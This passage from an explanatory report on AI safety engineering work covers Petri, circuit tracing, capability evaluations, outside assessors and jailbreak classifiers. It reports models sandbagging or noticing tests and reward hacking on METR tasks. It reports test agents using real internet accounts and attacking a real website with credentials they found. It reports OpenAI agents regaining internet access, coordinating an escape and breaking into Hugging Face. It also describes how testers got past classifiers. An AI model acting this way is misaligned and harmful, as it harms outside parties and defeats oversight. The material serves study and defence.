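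Petri's third version separates the auditor from the target so that users can modify each independently. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others will trust the results. Meridian Labs' add-on, *Petri Dish*, runs the target inside real programming tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with their real instructions. Realism is still difficult to judge. When Anthropic gave auditors a library of real instructions and tools, it found signs that a model asked to tell tests from real conversations may just pick the more harmful conversation as the test.

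### Circuit tracing

Petri shows what a model does but gives only indirect evidence of why. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the reason inside the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses it to follow the steps by which Anthropic's models predicted the next word.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Most layers have two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. The MLP's individual neurons are hard to interpret because one may respond to several unrelated ideas.

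#### Recording the model and training a stand-in

Engineers start by running the model on a large amount of text and recording its activations, the numbers that flow into and out of every MLP. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest run used activations from about 16 billion tokens.

They then train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. It represents the model's work with "features" that people can often interpret, such as one that responds to the word "digital". If $x^{\ell}$ is the information entering layer $\ell$, the features active there are

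$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the weights that carry features from layer $\ell'$ to layer $\ell$. Training reduces the gap between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real output, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, but an average of only 235 were active per token, so a person has far fewer to examine.

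Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a rough stand-in for the whole model. For a small 18-layer research model, the best stand-in chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest predictions. To study one prompt, engineers add a correction for the remaining error at each layer and keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. The stand-in then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may still compute it differently.

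#### Building and pruning the graph

The next step is a graph of what influenced what. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error corrections and the possible next tokens. The strength of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the second. If $a_s$ is 3 and the weight is 0.5, the first feature adds 1.5 to the input of the second.

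Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so engineers remove the nodes that matter least. They put the link strengths into a matrix $M$, ignoring signs and scaling the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. $M^2$ then gives the influence that travels over two links, $M^3$ over three, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

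where $I$ is the identity matrix. By default, engineers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually cuts their number to about a tenth. The choice is a compromise. On one prompt the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than unexplained error.

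#### Testing the graph by changing a feature

A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so engineers test it by changing a feature in that model and checking whether the effects match the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9, which fits the graph well. But when they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the graph was only a partial explanation.

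Broader tests were also mixed. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers made the same change in the stand-in model and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, so short chains of cause and effect in the graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

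Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model looked at one word and not another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its choice of option B to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found features that seemed to mark the correct answer only after further investigation. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to attention four months later. The method also has trouble with unusual text. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error correction, and they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious gap for safety work, since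 people trying to misuse a model often write strange prompts.

### Why interpretability needs software engineers

The mathematics of circuit tracing is fairly compact, and much of the difficulty lies in handling the data. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how this became a problem when the team was training sparse autoencoders, an earlier tool for finding features. The team had to shuffle the recorded activations so that the autoencoder wouldn't learn false patterns from their order. At first the data fitted on a single chip, but by the time of a 2023 paper it had grown to 100 billion data points of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

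To shuffle larger datasets, the team first split the work into many jobs, each of which read the whole dataset and kept its own share. If each job could hold 100 gigabytes, shuffling 100 terabytes would take 1,000 jobs, which would read 100,000 terabytes in total. Shuffling took hours, and later days.

The replacement shuffled the data in passes. Each job reads a different part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into 100 files. Matching files, one from each job, form a smaller pile that still has to be shuffled. Every pass makes the piles 100 times smaller, until each one fits in memory. On the same assumptions, shuffling 100 terabytes takes three passes, which means reading about 300 terabytes. The team adapted the technique from a blog post, and without it the experiments would have kept stalling for lack of data.

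Displaying the features was another large job. For each of millions of features, engineers had to search 100 million tokens for the passages that activated it most strongly, then collect the surrounding text. The passages were scattered across the dataset, so the engineers first sorted the necessary data by groups of features. The team had 18 members in June 2024 and wanted at least five more senior engineers. It put little effort into infrastructure for an idea until experiments suggested the idea worked, because most research ideas fail.

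The tools have changed since then, and the data problem has grown. In March 2026 Anthropic still listed collecting and shuffling activations as a typical project, now with petabytes of data, compared with a tenth of a petabyte in the 2023 dataset. Cross-layer transcoders have replaced sparse autoencoders in circuit tracing, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the method in much the same form. With 18 layers, training a cross-layer transcoder moves roughly 18 times as much data between chips as training a separate transcoder for each layer, so Ameisen and colleagues advise engineers to spend more time on network performance.

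Researchers are still improving the transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers within a fixed total. This modestly raised the replacement score, from 0.577 to 0.617, and the related but less strict completeness score, from 0.894 to 0.902.

### Engineers and scientists

At Anthropic, engineers and scientists share most of the work. Members of the interpretability team often switch between the two roles, building just enough software to run an experiment and then returning to the research question. However, Anthropic said in an earlier version of its careers page that candidates fell into two distinct groups, one with stronger engineering experience and the other with stronger research experience, and that it had adapted its interviews accordingly.

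OpenAI calls its alignment oversight job "Researcher" but expects the person to build training pipelines and production systems. Google DeepMind separates research from engineering more clearly. Its July advertisement for a research engineer offers places as either a research scientist or a software engineer, depending on background. Requirements also vary within a company. Anthropic asks its alignment engineers for some AI research experience but requires none for the interpretability job, where a strong infrastructure engineer can be useful before learning the science.

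Anthropic tells applicants that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author. *Circuit Tracing* fits the claim. It has 27 authors, eight of them marked as core contributors, and its contribution statement has six headings, including one for infrastructure and tooling, one for the interactive graph interface, and one that combines writing and review with infrastructure. Building the software therefore earned authorship, though in some fields it would earn only an acknowledgment. The paper by Kamath and colleagues has 11 authors, including Ameisen, who is one of its two core research contributors.

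However, neither author list gives job titles, and Anthropic has used a single title for engineers and researchers, so outsiders can't tell whether the first authors were hired as engineers. Two papers are also too few to confirm a claim about all such papers. An applicant who cares about authorship could ask which recent papers had a first author who was hired through the engineering interviews.

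### What inside access adds

Circuit tracing requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because nobody can record the activations without them. Companies don't release the weights of models like Claude, so normally only their own staff can trace those models. Ameisen and colleagues also relied on Anthropic's pretraining and fine-tuning teams, which trained the models they studied, and its systems team, which ran the computing cluster. The researchers used some of Haiku's fine-tuning data to train its transcoder, which few outsiders could have done.

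Computing power is less of an obstacle for small models. By one estimate, training a transcoder for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and training one for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, they would cost roughly $630 and $11,500, before any failed runs. A transcoder for a frontier model would cost far more.

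Outsiders can do a lot with open models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the development of *circuit-tracer*, a library the company released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). It builds and displays attribution graphs, and lets users change features to test them. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three outside groups. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied circuit tracing to a small open model that handles both images and text, using transcoders that the researchers trained themselves.

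These projects involve many of the same engineering problems on a smaller scale. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used *circuit-tracer* but kept only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, and its developers got some of their resources from the governments of Ontario and Canada. An engineer without a job at a frontier company can therefore practise every step described above and publish the results.

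Petri needs even less access, because it works through the interfaces that companies sell to developers. Anthropic says its fellows also mostly use open models and public interfaces. But some companies hide part of their models' reasoning, and some don't let users write the start of the model's reply, so outsiders can't run every test on every model.

The larger advantage of working inside is that engineers can act on the results. An outsider who finds that a model deceives its users can report it, usually after release. An engineer at the company may be able to test the model before release, look for the cause in its training and help change it. At OpenAI, the alignment oversight team can also compare its test results with what agents do in real use.

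## Engineering for evaluations and red teaming

Evaluation engineers measure a new model's dangerous abilities, and executives use the results when deciding whether to release it and with what protections. Red teaming overlaps with this work but is more open-ended than an evaluation, which measures one ability under fixed conditions. Some of the people who do this work inside Anthropic and OpenAI are paid by other organisations.

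### Building a dangerous-capability evaluation

Before a company can test whether its new model could break into a business's computer network without human help, someone has to choose that harm and state exactly what the test should establish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether they want to find the model's best performance, compare several models on equal terms or check how well protections withstand an attack. Each of these aims needs a different test setup.

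Engineers can't let a model attack a real business, so they design tasks that stand in for the attack. The simplest are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is more realistic, with several connected machines arranged like an office network. But if nobody is defending that network, a successful attack on it is only weak evidence that the model could break into a business with its own security staff.

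The tasks run in an isolated environment, usually a group of virtual machines with invented accounts and files and no internet access. Engineers then give the model a harness, the software that lets it use tools, track its progress and recover from mistakes. A poor harness can hide an ability. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when its harness preserved the relevant parts of a long session as it grew. Engineers may also switch off protections, since a model's refusal to attack reveals little about whether it could. METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its tests, as well as the final version.

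The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so engineers run many attempts, each with a token budget. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget on its cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. In such a case, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A program can check whether the model found the flag, but someone also has to examine how the model found it. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate. If an attempt costs $200 and one in ten succeeds, a break-in costs an attacker about $2,000 on average, which many criminals could afford. The engineers then report the result, the setup and any remaining doubts to the people who decide on the release.

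### Which roles own which steps

In May 2026 Google DeepMind was seeking two risk assessment engineers in London to identify new routes to harm, forecast risks that aren't yet serious, and design ways to measure risk before and after the company adds protections. The job posting, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, covers loss of control, automated AI research, cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Computing power and staff time are limited, so the team prioritizes the most informative measurements. The team is part of Rohin Shah's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which therefore works on current and next-generation models as well as models further in the future.

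Engineers on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team do more building. They create autonomous agents that behave like an adversary's, then develop defensive agents to detect, disrupt or outcompete them. A February 2026 copy of the job advert for *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* also lists cyber war games and connecting Claude to robots and other hardware to study physical risks. The team was part of the company's policy organisation, and its engineers turn findings into demonstrations for policymakers. Some of this is close to capabilities work, because an environment used to train a defensive agent may also make the model better at acting autonomously.

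OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* job is mainly about protections, despite being on the Preparedness team. The posting, online on 20 November 2026, lists five duties, only one of which is testing and red teaming. The engineer attacks OpenAI's own safeguards with new exploits and automated attacks, then improves those safeguards. The job may disappoint someone who mainly wants to measure what models can do.

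The team's other opening, online in October 2026, was OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing more and more of the work of building their successors. The job includes tracking how much of the technical staff's work AI can do and improving risk assessments before release. Engineers also stress-test the monitors that look for misbehaviour, and may train a model to misbehave in a way no released model does, so they can study it. Both advertisements describe Preparedness as a working team. That supports OpenAI's denial that it closed the team, although advertisements can keep old wording after a reorganisation.

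None of the four advertisements gives one role exclusive charge of a step, so the table shows the closest match to the listed duties.

| Step | Closest advertised role |
|---|---|
| Choose the harm | Google DeepMind, risk assessment |
| Design the tasks | Google DeepMind, risk assessment; Anthropic, Frontier Red Team |
| Build the environment and the model's tools | Anthropic, Frontier Red Team |
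| Run the attempts | Anthropic, Frontier Red Team; OpenAI, cyber risks (for tests of safeguards) |
| Score them and check the measurement | OpenAI, self-improvement; Google DeepMind, risk assessment |
| Report to decision-makers | Google DeepMind, risk assessment; OpenAI, self-improvement |

### How much ten runs can show

In April and May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested two model versions on a simulated network attack. One finished it in 3 of 10 runs and a newer one in 6 of 10. The newer version looks twice as good, but ten runs are compatible with a wide range of true success rates. One way to calculate that range is the Wilson interval. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate in $n$ runs, the interval is

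$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments. For the older version, $\hat p$ is 0.3 and $n$ is 10, which gives $(0.492 \pm 0.343)/1.384$, or about 11% to 60%. For the newer version it gives $(0.792 \pm 0.359)/1.384$, or about 31% to 83%.

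The intervals overlap a good deal, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so a direct check is better. If the versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, one version or the other would get at least six of them about 37% of the time. The runs alone therefore don't show which version is better.

With 100 runs of each version and unchanged success rates, the intervals would shrink to about 22–40% and 50–69%, and the newer version would clearly be ahead. But at 100 million tokens a run, testing both versions would take 20 billion tokens, which is expensive.

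The release decision may not depend on which version is better, because the older one has already completed the attack three times. Even if its true success rate were 11%, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Broken tasks and models that notice the test

More runs don't help if the task is broken. A missing file or an ambiguous instruction can make a capable model fail, while a stray copy of the answer can make a weak one succeed. Models may also have seen a task in training or be able to look it up. Engineers try to prevent this by writing new tasks and keeping them private. They also check whether the model can reproduce details before it has solved anything. OpenAI wants evaluators to review samples for such problems in every assessment, because a task that worked before may not work with a newer model.

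How evaluators treat cheating can change a result by half. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.4's results first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A single number is hard to use if the report doesn't explain how cheating was handled.

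A model that detects a test can distort the result by behaving better than usual or by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to avoid a consequence. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging in a setup where it appeared that high scores might lead OpenAI to block the model's release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task.

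But its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% in the versions without the threat. It may have answered honestly because it recognised the test. Engineers can't rule this out from the answers alone, so they compare matched versions of a test and read the model's reasoning. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to that reasoning since GPT-5.

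### Tests that reached real systems

Some failures of test design have affected people outside the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed two cases from July 2026 in which models being tested at outside organisations acted on the public internet. In both, the evaluators had weakened the usual protections to measure the models' full ability.

The first was at the UK AI Security Institute. Its engineers had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The engineers named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but didn't explain how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. Some agents then used real outside accounts and services while looking for a way into the simulated network. The institute found 19 such events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved one or more models from another company.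 The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the fourth day of the evaluation, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

The other case resulted from a mistake by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but had misconfigured the environment so that they did. In one exercise, the target's invented name happened to match a real website. A model attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found. Irregular paused the evaluations and notified those affected. It also reported related incidents in the same testing environment involving other developers' models.

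Neither mistake required an unusually capable model, and ordinary engineering could have reduced the risk of both. Engineers can name targets using internet domains reserved for testing, which nobody can register, and can try to connect to outside systems from inside the environment before running a model there. Written rules for internet use would have helped at the institute, although an agent may not follow them. Yet none of the four job advertisements lists securing the test environment as a duty. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access, and how testers handle credentials, monitor agents and decide to stop.

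A more serious incident the same month began in OpenAI's own testing. Its agents regained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, taking more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning for tighter control of OpenAI, stresses how many staff decisions lay behind the attack. Employees had to decide how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, how closely to supervise it, what to do when they found agents coordinating an escape, and how soon to resume. This list fairly describes the judgments that evaluation staff make.

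### What the results decide

Companies publish many of their results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. Outside groups also contribute to these cards. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests of strategic deception, scheming and sabotage for GPT-5.6 Sol's July 2026 card. The tests included comparisons with recent OpenAI models and with the model's own earlier checkpoints.

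According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by the commentator thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of at least 1.5. That estimate bears on Anthropic's decisions because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and made its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. With a range that wide, two careful evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model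 has crossed a threshold.

METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted Anthropic's judgment that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous report. In its May review, METR (2026) found that a survey of how staff used the models was too small and too coarse to support Anthropic's conclusion about risk.

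Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended this in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, and accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to verify. His argument is reasonable, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgment, which depends on what Anthropic lets METR see.

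### Assessors employed elsewhere

Until recently, most outside evaluators worked at a distance. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it accessed the model and its raw reasoning through OpenAI's API, received written answers to questions, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. An embedded assessor works inside the company and can also examine how the company trained and monitored the model.

OpenAI signed agreements with four such assessors on 16 November 2026. The terms below come from the assessors and OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

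| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Approved employees only; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
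| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Only one run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is unsettled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
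| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, in OpenAI's words | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has negotiated some protection for its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any gaps affect its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

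#### The dispute over access

Critics compare these terms with the promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

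Others question the assessors' independence. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they speak to. Thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but likens Goodfire's role to contract work, and notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

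OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for important safety claims.

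This partly answers the complaint about interviews, but OpenAI still controls who talks to whom. The lack of standards also doesn't explain why the company promised employee-like access and then offered less. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Nightingale researchers were warning that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

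#### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic had announced broader access a month earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. This programme is separate from the 11-week study of research speed.

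Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, and METR's tier adds employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

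METR's terms are the closest either company has come to treating an outside evaluator like staff. They still depend on Anthropic's goodwill, because Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Money is less of a concern because METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it free access and tokens.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. METR has already run into this problem at OpenAI. Two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that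 the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

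## Engineering for safeguards, monitoring and containment

Once evaluators find that a model could help someone commit a serious crime, other engineers have to build the protections. Much of their work, such as moving data, keeping services running and responding to alerts, is close to ordinary software engineering. Some protect the public from people who misuse a model. Others limit what a model can do on its own initiative, which became much more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

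### Jobs that deal with misuse

The job in OpenAI's *Software Engineer, AI Safety* (March 2026) is much like one in a bank's fraud department. The engineer builds and maintains systems that detect abuse and moderate content, fixes live incidents, and builds tools to address their causes. The software is standard for a large web service, including Python, the database Postgres, Kafka for streams of data, and Kubernetes for running programs across many machines.

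Google DeepMind combines this kind of work with changes to the model itself. In April 2026 it was hiring an engineer in London to be accountable for the safety of the latest Gemini models in areas such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), some defences are added to the model through further training, while others, such as logging and monitoring, run outside it. The engineer is also responsible for the data pipeline that measures whether the defences work, and has to keep the model useful to people with honest questions.

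Anthropic separates early safeguards research from production work. Safeguards Labs, which the company still called new in July 2026, looks for better ways to detect misuse and identify malicious accounts. Its engineers analyse stored usage data, then test promising ideas on part of the live traffic. If an idea works, other Safeguards teams build it into the production system. Anthropic's *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026) gives a planned ratio of about three researchers to one software engineer, so most software jobs are probably in the production teams.

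### From a request to human review

Suppose a user hides a request for nerve agent instructions in a long story about a chemist and sends it to Claude. Claude's training should make it refuse, but jailbreaks sometimes succeed, so a separate system also checks the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which Anthropic tried on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

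The first check is a linear probe, a short calculation on Claude's own activations as it writes. For each token $t$, the probe estimates the probability that the conversation is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from the model's layers, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. On Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

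One suspicious word shouldn't end a conversation, so the system keeps a running average of the probe's scores. Training the probe is harder than running it because each label applies to a whole conversation. A harmful conversation may open with harmless chemistry, and a probe that learned to treat that opening as harmful would also block students. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe gave the highest scores for harm.

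If the average crosses a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic was sent to this classifier. It reads the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. If the combined score is too high, the user gets no more of the answer.

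Blocking one answer isn't enough, because the user can try again. OpenAI may block the output, send the request to a safer or less capable model, or refer the case for enforcement, according to SC Media. Automated systems and human reviewers then consider how serious the case is, whether the user has done it before and what the law requires. OpenAI has banned accounts linked to state-sponsored groups.

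Building the Anthropic system took a lot of software work. Of the paper's 29 authors, 14 contributed to the infrastructure for the probes and classifiers, and another helped monitor the classifiers on live traffic.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first version used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Engineers wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-English rules about what Claude may help with, and generated artificial training examples from it. One rule might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Engineers can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating more examples, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents as a major advantage.

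The first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also required 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Testers later got past them with answers that looked harmless when read without the question.

Anthropic's engineers then tried a single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. It was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run than the first design. They cut the cost by putting a smaller classifier in front of it, then reduced the cost further by replacing the smaller one with the probe. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

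| System | Computing cost relative to the first design | Serious attacks found per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, retested | 100% | 18.71 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 8.85 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.05 | 0.050% |

A serious attack here means one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

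The final design saves a lot of computing power, but the evidence that it is harder to beat is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious attack on it in about 198,000 attempts. At the two-classifier system's rate, they would have expected 1.7, and if attempts are independent, they would have found one or none almost half the time by chance. At the first design's rate, that would have happened about 12% of the time. No tester found a universal jailbreak, one that works on all the questions, in roughly 1,700 hours. But expert testers outside the bounty programme did find some for the two-classifier system, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

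The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the version of the first design that Cunningham and colleagues retested refused only 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the fall about a third. The final design also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate designs.

Google DeepMind also screens conversations with a probe first, according to *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of research from January 2026.

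### Why most alarms are false

Harmful conversations are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Take an invented case in which 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If $p$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

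$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.9\%$$

If a person spent five minutes on each flag, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours, and more than 99% of that time would go to innocent users.

A second check that looks only at flagged conversations can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half the flags are right and review takes 16 hours. The first classifier would have to make a hundred times fewer false alarms to do equally well alone. But adding the second check means the system misses ten harmful conversations instead of five.

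The second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it confirms 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, 2,000 remain and only 4% of flags are correct. This is one reason to pair a probe with an ordinary classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two disagreed more often about jailbreak attempts than two ordinary classifiers did, and that combining them worked better than using either alone.

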